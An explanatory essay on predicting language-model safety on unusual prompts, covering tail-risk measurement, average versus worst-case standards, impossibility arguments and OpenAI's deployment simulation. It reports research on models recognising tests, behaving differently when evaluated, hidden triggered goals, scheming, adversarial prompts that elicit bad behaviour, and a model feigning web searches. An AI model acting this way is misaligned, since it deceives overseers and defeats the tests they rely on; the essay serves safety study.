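# Whether a language model that behaves well on ordinary prompts will behave well on unusual ones, and what a safety decision needs to know

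## How a prompt becomes behaviour, and which prompts count as unusual

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text that plausibly follows it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies: the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any standing instructions from the developer. Companies use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer customers, write software and carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Before release, a developer tests its model on a collection of prompts. These are a tiny part of what people will later type, so a model can do well on nearly all of them and still give a dangerous answer to a question that somebody phrases oddly or asks in a language the testers never tried.

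How much a model's failures matter depends on how it is used. A use is high-stakes if a single failure could cause irreversible harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concluded that current techniques can lower failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It also noted that AI systems give inconsistent outputs even for identical or similar inputs. This inconsistency comes from how a model produces a reply.

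### From a prompt to a reply

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

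A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over replies, and the user sees one draw from it.

Developers control the random choice of the next token mainly through a setting called temperature. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.99 and 0.01, and at temperature 2 they become 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the reply should be the same every time, but in practice it often varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from randomness in the implementation, which persists at temperature 0.

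*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that gives an idea of the size of this effect. The company's engineers asked the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies differed because the load on the server kept changing. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten arithmetic was slower, and in a separate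 test it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of variation in the token probabilities of four smaller models. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, and those near 0 or 1 changed much less. So ordinary sampling is probably the larger source of variation for rare failures. This inference is tentative because the paper measured absolute changes, and a very small probability can double with almost no absolute change.

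Because replies vary, one reply is weak evidence even about the prompt that produced it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small, open, safety-trained models. They first took a single reply to each request, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single-reply test, but with 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also had 1.6% on single replies but reached only 63.9% with 10,000, a difference between the models that the single-reply test missed. Some of the increase may be grading error, since another language model judged the replies and a request counted as a failure if even one of its 10,000 replies was wrongly marked harmful.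 Still, a tester cannot tell from a single refusal whether the chance of a harmful reply is 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

Without any randomness, each prompt would either always fail or never fail, but we would still be uncertain about which prompts fail.

### What the training stages contribute

Developers build a model in stages, which together produce the probabilities above. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, a model has to reproduce how the people in it would talk and act. After pretraining, a model can therefore continue a text as a careful doctor or a swindler would, depending on what the text so far suggests. In 2021, researchers even got such a model to serve as a crude assistant by placing fourteen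 sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

Post-training makes that assistant the default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning that rewards the kinds of replies human raters prefer, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and follow its developer's rules.

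Post-training narrows the range of likely replies. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites an estimate by Yang and Holtzman that the number of plausible next steps at each point in a text falls from about 12 in a pretrained model to about 1.2 after alignment training. This is why a modern assistant seems so consistent in everyday use. But the less likely continuations keep some probability, and one improbable token near the start can determine the rest of the reply. Marks and colleagues observe that once a reply has begun by complying with a harmful request, the most likely continuation is further compliance.

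Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining made available, and that people can predict much of a model's behaviour by asking what that character would do. They are unsure how complete this account is. It fits some inputs badly, such as near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They think these strings exploit bugs in the underlying model and don't change the character. If they are right, reasoning about character should help more with a new moral dilemma than with a near-gibberish string. Models can also drift from the character when the text is readable. *The Assistant Axis* documents a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress during which the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its Assistant pattern.

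Users rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and sometimes a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The model's failure rate can therefore differ from the system's. Agents are systems that plan and act through tools such as a web browser. What a tool returns becomes part of the agent's next prompt, so much of the text that shapes the agent's behaviour comes from neither the user nor the developer.

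### Three kinds of unusual prompt

A prompt can be unusual in its wording, its form or the situation it describes.

A rewording changes the phrasing, tone, format or spelling of a request but not its meaning. Someone who types "whats the max dose" is asking the same thing as someone who writes a full sentence. Even very small changes of this kind can alter a model's answers. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) found that adding one space changed over 500 of 11,000 answers from a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old.

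A prompt has an unfamiliar form if its language, genre or notation was rare in the model's training, or at least in its safety training, even if the request itself is ordinary. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports higher average scores for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of a goal, in languages with little training text, though flaws in translating the test may explain part of the gap. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) found that a change of form can also weaken safe behaviour more than it weakens the ability to do a task.

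An unfamiliar situation is a task or conflict that training did not contain, and the prompt that presents it may be in plain English. For example, an agent that manages warehouse orders, with instructions that cover only stock levels, might find signs that its supervisor is falsifying safety records. The combination is new even though every sentence the agent reads is ordinary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes the general point that distribution shift for language models includes changes in goals and in how people and systems interact with the model. Training may not carry over to such cases. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an extra stage of training meant to give a model good motivations, and found that it generalised inconsistently to behaviours the training had not demonstrated. Most of those experiments used one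 fairly simple setting, so the result is a reason for caution but does not establish how often this happens.

These differences affect what a tester can check. Software can reword a request in thousands of ways, and the tester can judge each reply against the reply to the original. A faithful translation allows nearly the same comparison. The warehouse case has no original to compare with, and reasonable people may disagree about what the agent should do.

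Researchers often describe all three kinds as "out of distribution", meaning that the prompt is of a kind absent or very rare in some body of text. The term is incomplete unless they specify which body of text, because the same kind of prompt can be in distribution for one and out of distribution for another. Health questions in Swahili, for example, may be reasonably common in the pretraining text, rare in the safety training and missing from the developer's tests, but make up most of the traffic at a clinic in Tanzania. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use separate notation for the distributions of evaluation prompts and deployment prompts, and warn that a test can miss failures when the two differ.

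A prompt is seldom simply in or out of distribution for pretraining text, because that text is a weighted mixture of a great many sources and almost everything appears in it somewhere. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a toy model only on simple stories without misspellings. Typos were therefore out of distribution for that model by construction, and a typo in every word raised the number of internal features active in one of its layers by nearly 30%. Llama 3.1 8B's web-scale training text almost certainly included misspellings, yet its accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words contained a typo. This drop is not direct evidence about safety, but it is a reason to distrust the argument that a model will cope with a kind of text because it has seen that kind before.

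### Average, tail and worst case

The basic quantity is the per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that one sampled reply to a fixed prompt is a failure. A failure is a reply or action that breaks the rule under test. Jones and colleagues call this probability the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt and taking the fraction that are failures. The other measures in this part of the subject all summarise these probabilities over many prompts.

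Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant receives three differently worded requests for the maximum safe dose of the same painkiller. A reply counts as a failure if it states a dangerous dose. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | Share of traffic | Failure probability | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Text-message shorthand | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
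| Capitals, with the drug's name misspelt | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 200 |

The average failure rate weights each probability by its share of traffic:

0.9 × 0 + 0.099 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00021

That is about 2.1 failures in 10,000 requests. The tail is the small share of prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Here it is the 0.1% of requests that use the third wording, which account for about 95% of the failures. The worst case is the highest failure probability over all prompts the model could receive, which is 1 in 5 in this example.

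The average failure rate depends on the traffic as much as on the model. If a new group of customers raised the third wording from 0.1% to 1% of requests, the average would climb to about 20 in 10,000 with no change in the model. The worst case would stay at 1 in 5, because it doesn't depend on how often anybody uses a wording. The worst case is also much harder to find for a real model, which accepts more prompts than anyone could list, than for the invented pharmacy assistant, which has only three possible prompts. Jones and colleagues instead use the highest failure probability among a given number of prompts drawn from a stated distribution. That figure tends to rise as the number of prompts grows, but it can remain well below the true worst case if the distribution hardly ever produces the most dangerous prompts.

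They also define an aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each request drawn at random from the pharmacy's traffic has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, but over 10,000 such requests, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 88%.

Predicting each reply is different from bounding how often, and how badly, replies go wrong. In the pharmacy example, about 200 of 1,000 requests in the third wording will fail, and nobody can say which. We still know how often failures occur because the example gives the shares and the probabilities. For a real model, somebody has to estimate both. Conversely, a model running with no randomness gives the same reply each time to a prompt already tried, but the tester may still have no idea how often untried prompts fail. Measuring severity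 takes separate evidence, because a failure rate counts a slightly high dose and a lethal one alike. A pharmacist who checks every dose before a customer acts on it can limit the harm even if they can't predict any of the replies.

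## Choosing between average behaviour and the worst case as the standard

The invented pharmacy assistant states a dangerous dose in about 2 of every 10,000 replies on average, but in 1 of every 5 replies to the worst wording of a prompt. A manager deciding whether to approve it must choose which figure to judge it by. The choice depends mainly on how much harm one failure does and whether anyone can undo it.

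### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) splits alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, roughly into low-stakes situations and catastrophes. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters then, over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the model. In a high-stakes use, retraining could come too late.

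His formal definition uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, compared with the best alternative, if the system behaves well from then on. Let d be the delay, counted in decisions, before a retrained model takes over, and let T be the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, below a constant times

ρ × d × √T

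The product ρ × d is the damage the system could do before anybody corrects it. Suppose a shop's assistant handles 1,000 refund requests a day, its worst possible decision costs £40, and the company can fix a fault within a week. Then ρ × d is £40 × 7,000, or £280,000, which is the loss if every decision that week goes as badly as possible. A large retailer could absorb that. But if an agent at a hospital can delete the only copy of the patient records, a single decision could do more harm than anybody would accept, and faster retraining wouldn't prevent it.

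The square root means that a hundred times as many decisions raises the permitted loss only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision shrinks over time. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for convex problems, which have no false low points where training could get stuck. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly even though they are not convex, but his argument is heuristic.

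If the goal is met, failures on unusual prompts are tolerable in a low-stakes use. When customers start writing in a new way, the model may do badly until the developer trains it on the new prompts. By the definition of low stakes, it does little harm in the meantime. However, somebody has to notice the failures for this to work. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. For example, an assistant might slightly favour expensive medicines without ever giving an alarming reply.

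The researcher Daniel Ziegler described the same division to Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Developers need a way to judge outputs well enough to train on them. Even if that judgement were perfect during training, they would still need a model that gets things right almost every time in use, because a capable system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. Average performance is therefore a sufficient standard only where people can recognise bad outputs and have time to correct them. Both conditions depend on the product as well as the model, so the same model can be low-stakes at the shop and high-stakes at the hospital.

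### What a small failure rate adds up to

With an average failure rate p over N requests, the expected number of failures is Np, and the earlier formula for the chance of at least one becomes

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a failure rate of 1 in a million, the results are:

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
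| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |

In one million requests, the expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%, because some runs of a million contain two or more failures and about 37% contain none. The expected number is correct even when failures come in clusters, but the 63% figure assumes that failures are independent.

The shop needs only the expected count, since five failures in five million requests cost £200 at £40 each. The hospital needs the last column, because even one failure could permanently destroy records. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a million requests, p has to be about 1 in 100 million, and showing this by testing alone would take hundreds of millions of tests without a failure. Ziegler told Filan that AI systems must never take irrecoverable control from humanity, but that a low rate of more recoverable failures might be acceptable.

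### How far an average carries

Even when the mix of prompts changes, a measured average can still limit the failure rate, provided that no prompt becomes much more common. Write f(x) for the failure probability of prompt x, P(x) for its share of the tested traffic and Q(x) for its share of the new traffic. If Q(x) is at most k times P(x) for every prompt, then

new rate = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ k × Σ P(x) f(x) = k × old rate

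If no prompt becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate rises at most k-fold. The pharmacy assistant's average failure rate is 0.021%, so with k = 20 the new rate can't exceed 0.42%, or 42 failures in 10,000 requests. The real maximum is close to this bound. The rate would be 0.41% if the misspelt wording in capitals grew from 0.1% to 2% of requests and the text-message shorthand made up all the rest.

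The manager can use this bound without knowing which wording is dangerous. It requires only a measured average and a limit on how far the traffic can shift. For a use that can tolerate 42 failures in 10,000, the bound guarantees an acceptable failure rate if the traffic changes moderately.

The bound does not cover prompts that had no share of the tested traffic, because k times zero is zero. Suppose customers begin to dictate their questions, and the garbled, untested transcripts produce a dangerous dose half the time. If these transcripts make up 1% of requests, the failure rate becomes about 0.52%, above the supposed limit of 0.42%, even though no old wording has become more common. A weaker bound does cover this case. If at most 1% of the traffic is new and the rest keeps its old mix, the failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point, however bad the new prompts are. That might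 satisfy the shop, but it is far too loose for anyone who needs a failure rate of 1 in 100 million.

Neither bound helps much when somebody selects prompts on purpose. A person who has found the worst wording can use it every time, although it made up only one in 1,000 prompts in the pharmacy's traffic. That person will get a dangerous answer 20% of the time, and has an 89% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts. Selection can also happen without malice, since customers may share a phrasing that gets quick answers, or a program may automatically reword a request until the model stops refusing.

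Measuring k is also difficult in practice. Almost every long prompt is new as an exact string, so a company can only count kinds of prompt, such as "questions in shorthand". The bound then holds only if the failure rate within each kind stays the same. If the shorthand questions used to be about painkillers and are now about insulin, their failure rate has changed even if their share of traffic has not.

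### A worst-case standard that a model could meet

A worst-case standard avoids these difficulties because it applies to every prompt, however rare. Encryption designers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper. A design that works under this assumption also works in easier cases, so the designers don't have to estimate how many eavesdroppers there are. A worst-case guarantee for a language model would likewise hold whatever mix of prompts the model received and however hard somebody searched for a bad one.

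Taken literally, the worst-case standard is impossible to meet. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so a dangerous reply has a probability above zero on every prompt. People and other engineered systems would fail it too, since any pilot can have a stroke and no bridge withstands every force. This is a good objection to demanding zero failures, but it doesn't make good average behaviour sufficient. A manager can still set a maximum failure probability for each prompt in a stated class, much as engineers rate a bridge for a stated load.

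A percentile standard, which is a compromise between the average and the worst case, can miss rare failures. The pharmacy could require a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for 99.9% of requests. Its assistant would pass, because the wording that fails one time in five makes up only the remaining 0.1%.

The worst-case standard is also more achievable if it applies to fewer kinds of behaviour. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adopts from Christiano a notion of "acceptable" behaviour that must meet two conditions: people could be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour every time must not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable, but deception probably would not. The worst-case standard then applies only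 to a short list of behaviours, with average performance as the standard for everything else.

Never stating a dose above the printed maximum is more achievable than always giving the correct dose, because an assistant is always allowed to decline when it is unsure. Giving the correct dose every time would require it to understand every question. Average performance still has to be measured, since a model that declined everything would meet the worst-case standard. Ziegler's team faced this problem when it built a filter to stop a story generator from introducing injuries. A filter that rejected every sentence would have let no injuries through, so the team also measured how much the filter reduced the quality of the stories.

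Hubinger's notion needs amending for the pharmacy because he was mainly concerned with models that pursue the wrong aim, and a model that pursues the right one can still kill a customer by getting a dose wrong. A high-stakes user has to draw up its own list of unacceptable outcomes, and the pharmacy's list should include lethal doses, whatever their cause.

Even a short list is hard to verify. Hubinger notes that rewarding acceptable behaviour in training gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds when the prompts in use differ from those in training. His extreme example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody had published when he wrote. A model could behave acceptably unless its prompt contains those factors, which it could check with one multiplication. Testers who don't know the factors can't write the prompt that would expose the model. If somebody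 publishes them after the model is in use, a user's prompt could then trigger the misbehaviour.

### Arguments that nobody can predict a model's behaviour

Several authors go further and argue that prediction is impossible in principle. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and none of the arguments rules out all testing.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions some prompt will bring out a model's bad behaviour. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

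P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α applies before the model has read anything, and the prompt then changes it. A sentence that is more likely under the bad part raises that part's weight. Suppose α is 1 in a million and each sentence of a hostile prompt is ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After six sentences the two parts have about equal weight, and after eight the bad part has 99%. The general result is that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

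(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly an average sentence favours the bad part, and ε is how close the model's behaviour score must come to the bad part's score.

Because of the logarithm, improving average behaviour may do little for the worst case. If further safety training cuts α a thousandfold, any ordinary failures that come from the bad part become about a thousand times rarer, but the hostile prompt in the example needs only three more sentences. Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model with safety training. A few sentences were enough to shift its behaviour, and a standing instruction to behave well delayed the shift by about one sentence. They used a separately trained model to stand in for the bad part, because nobody can extract such a part from a real model.

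The theorem shows that some prompt can bring out a bad behaviour, provided that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt and that further sentences keep favouring it. A common short version omits these conditions and requires only that the behaviour have a non-zero probability. A persistent malicious character might meet the conditions, but a slip over a misspelt drug name probably doesn't. The theorem also establishes only that such a prompt exists, not how often ordinary users would write one. Choosing the best-behaved of n replies lengthens the necessary prompt by only (log n)/β sentences. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that can withhold every reply.

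In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask whether anybody can work out in advance how many mistakes a model will make on a request that it should handle safely. In their framework, the model makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether each token belongs in the safest reply. Littlestone's dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make, and it is hard to calculate. Manurangsi and Rubinstein had already shown that, if a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems is true, no algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Spelda and Stritecky also assume that users influence the model only through its prompt and lack full access to the safe replies.

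Spelda and Stritecky rule out an efficient general method for calculating the worst-case number of wrong tokens. A tester can still sample 10,000 replies and count the harmful ones without calculating Littlestone's dimension. The number of wrong tokens is also a poor measure of harm, since a reply can differ from the ideal one at many points and still be harmless. Spelda and Stritecky add that the same difficulty should hinder attackers, who can't calculate how to obtain a particular unsafe reply. This offers limited protection, because an attacker can simply try many prompts and keep the one that works.

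In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion article in *Scientific American*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that testing cannot show which rule a model has learned. A model that has told the truth in every test may have learned to tell the truth, or it may have learned to do so only until it gains power on some future date and to lie from then on. Every observation before that date fits both rules, so no test before then could distinguish them. Arvan also calls the possible prompts uncountable. This is an overstatement, because a model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but there are still far too many prompts to test.

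Arvan's argument shows that finite tests can't prove alignment. But his conclusion that they provide only an illusion of safety requires assuming that evidence is worthless unless it rules out every alternative. On that assumption, nobody could trust a bridge to stand tomorrow, because all the evidence so far also fits the hypothesis that it will collapse then. We trust the bridge because we know of nothing that would make it collapse tomorrow. Arvan does have a reason to treat language models differently, because a system with harmful goals would do best to hide them until it could act on them. This makes concealed aims a more serious possibility than a bridge collapsing on an arbitrary date, but it doesn't establish how probable they are.

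*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this concern into a theorem about "normative indistinguishability". The paper calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any cue that is more common in tests than in real use. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to such cues, and that two possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test in that set can tell the two models apart. Most of this conclusion is already in the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro says the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. Tests can still find failures and put an upper bound on how often they occur under the tested conditions.

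Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to avoid lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in later use do. An agent that depends on guardrails to find its way and one that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever they are missing can both pass every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because this one was trained deliberately to behave that way.

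The same paper contains a more encouraging result, a limit on how far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in tests:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two settings. I measures how much information the model's input gives about which setting the model is in. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could tell them apart only 51% of the time. Then no kind of failure can be more than 2 percentage points more common in use than in testing. The benefit of realistic tests can therefore be measured, even if the model has hidden aims. But 2 percentage points is a large margin for a high-stakes use, and tests this realistic are hard to make when real users keep inventing new prompts.

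### Predicting the result without the moves

None of these arguments requires a tester to foresee individual replies. People can often predict an outcome well without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says he could not guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, but could predict with some confidence that Kasparov would beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can predict that a friend driving to the airport will get there without knowing which way the friend will turn at each junction.

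Yudkowsky says that to make the second prediction, the visitor must know that the friend wants to get them to the flight, can plan well enough, and knows the city. A reader commenting in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, points out that the overall result of many coin tosses is predictable even though no goal is involved. In 10,000 fair tosses, the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. That prediction depends on the tosses being independent and the coin staying the same.

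We can make the coin's kind of prediction about a language model whenever somebody has measured its failure rate and the prompts keep coming from the same source. Np relies on this reasoning, which weakens as the prompts change. The friend's kind of prediction could in principle extend to situations nobody has tested, because a person who wants to reach the airport will find a way round a closed road. Current models often have the necessary skill and knowledge, but their aim is uncertain. A skilled driver with a different destination would get there just as reliably, so evidence of competence is reassuring only if we also have evidence about what the model is trying to do.

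Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can recognise the tests. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) argues that an AI system that simply wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations. He also explains that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings instead. For example, he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can derive that rate from the model's mechanism. Without knowing why the model works, nobody can tell which changes to its input would make it fail. The Alignment Research Center is trying to develop explanations that would allow such predictions, and Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

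The chess prediction is also limited to games that begin from the normal starting position. If an opponent could search through billions of positions and choose where the game began, Kasparov would lose, because some positions are lost for any player. A user who searches for a prompt that makes a model fail has a similar advantage. So even good evidence about a model's aims would justify more confidence about ordinary and moderately strange prompts than about prompts selected to make it fail.

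### Trusting people whose reactions nobody can foresee

We trust surgeons, pilots and babysitters without knowing how they would react to every strange remark, so it is unreasonable to insist on predicting a model's every response. The comparison is a weaker argument for giving a model the same authority as a person, because our trust in people is supported in ways that trust in a model may not be.

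Scale is one reason a rare failure matters more in a model than in a person. Imagine a clerk who makes a disastrous mistake on 1 request in a million and handles 50 requests a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years. Over those 500,000 requests, the clerk has a 39% chance of causing at least one disaster. A model with the same failure rate that answers 10 million requests a day would cause about ten disasters a day. Copies of a model also share weaknesses, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not work on another. A clerk can also remember a stranger who asked the same odd question yesterday, but in many products a user can start a new conversation and try again with a model that has no record of the first attempt.

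We can also judge a new babysitter by what we know of people in general. We have met thousands, and most share a basic reluctance to hurt a child. We have known language models for much less time, and they change with every release. But a developer can test a model in a million conversations and correct every copy at once, which an employer can't do with applicants or employees. Applicants also behave well at interviews, so the difficulty of judging someone who knows they are being tested isn't unique to models.

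Arvan concludes that we can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, by offering incentives and by deterring and correcting misbehaviour. On this view, adequate behaviour doesn't require a proof of good aims. But deterrence works only on someone who cares about the penalty and expects to be caught. Christiano fears that penalising bad behaviour in training could produce models that keep seeking reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty. Correction has to come before the irreversible harm, a limit Christiano identified for low-stakes settings.

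Where harm is irreversible, institutions add checks even on people they trust. A bank may require a second signature when an employee it has trusted for decades makes a large transfer. The equivalent for the pharmacy assistant is a separate program that blocks any stated dose above the printed maximum, however the customer words the question. That program can fail too, but it applies a simple rule, so a programmer can test it much more thoroughly than a language model. If it works, most of the remaining failures are unhelpful or confusing answers, which the pharmacy can reasonably judge by their average rate.

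## Measuring how a model behaves in ordinary use

A model's average failure rate depends on the mix of prompts used to test it, so measuring the rate in ordinary use requires prompts like those that ordinary users send. Most safety tests instead use prompts that developers wrote by hand, generated with another model, or picked from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. These prompts are useful for finding failures, but they give a poor estimate of how often failures will happen in ordinary use.

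### Why test prompts are a poor sample

A tester has to think of a type of failure before writing prompts for it, so hand-written tests miss failures that nobody thought of. In late 2025, for example, GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour at the time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call it "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

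Test prompts are also difficult on purpose. OpenAI's regular "Challenging Prompts" test consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of its replies to the test's prompts on that subject, against about 0.11% of its replies in ordinary ChatGPT use. A tester can't correct for this by scaling every result down, because GPT-5.4 never failed on the prompts about non-violent crime but failed about 11 times per 100,000 replies in ordinary use. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

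A further problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Test prompts are themselves unusual, and models can recognise them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

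Models also reason about being tested. Researchers searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the working text it writes before replying, for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. They found it in 62% of samples from tests for scheming and 0.12% of real conversations.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with the same models in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model behaves better when it knows somebody is watching. The results depended on what the model guessed the test was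 for. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the genuine warnings for planted ones.

Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to check the cause. Telling the agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose and telling them the wrong one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The real situations matched the test only roughly, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that a standard correction for evaluation awareness is unlikely to work, since the size and even the sign of the error depend on what purpose each model infers. Comparisons between models may be more reliable.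 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use.

A tester can't easily track how often models recognize tests by counting how often they mention them. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized as many and written less about them.

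### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid invented prompts by replaying conversations that users have already had. They call the method deployment simulation. If the pharmacy wanted to replace the model behind its assistant, it could take last month's questions from customers, delete the old answers and see how the new model replies. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The testers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
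2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The testers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grader for each one. A grader here is another language model with written instructions for deciding whether a reply counts as a failure. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
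5. If the company releases the model, the testers run the same graders on real conversations with it. They check whether they missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the expected direction and how close the forecasts were.

Freezing the graders stops anyone from redefining a failure after seeing the results. One reply per prompt is enough here because random variation in the replies largely averages out over hundreds of thousands of prompts.

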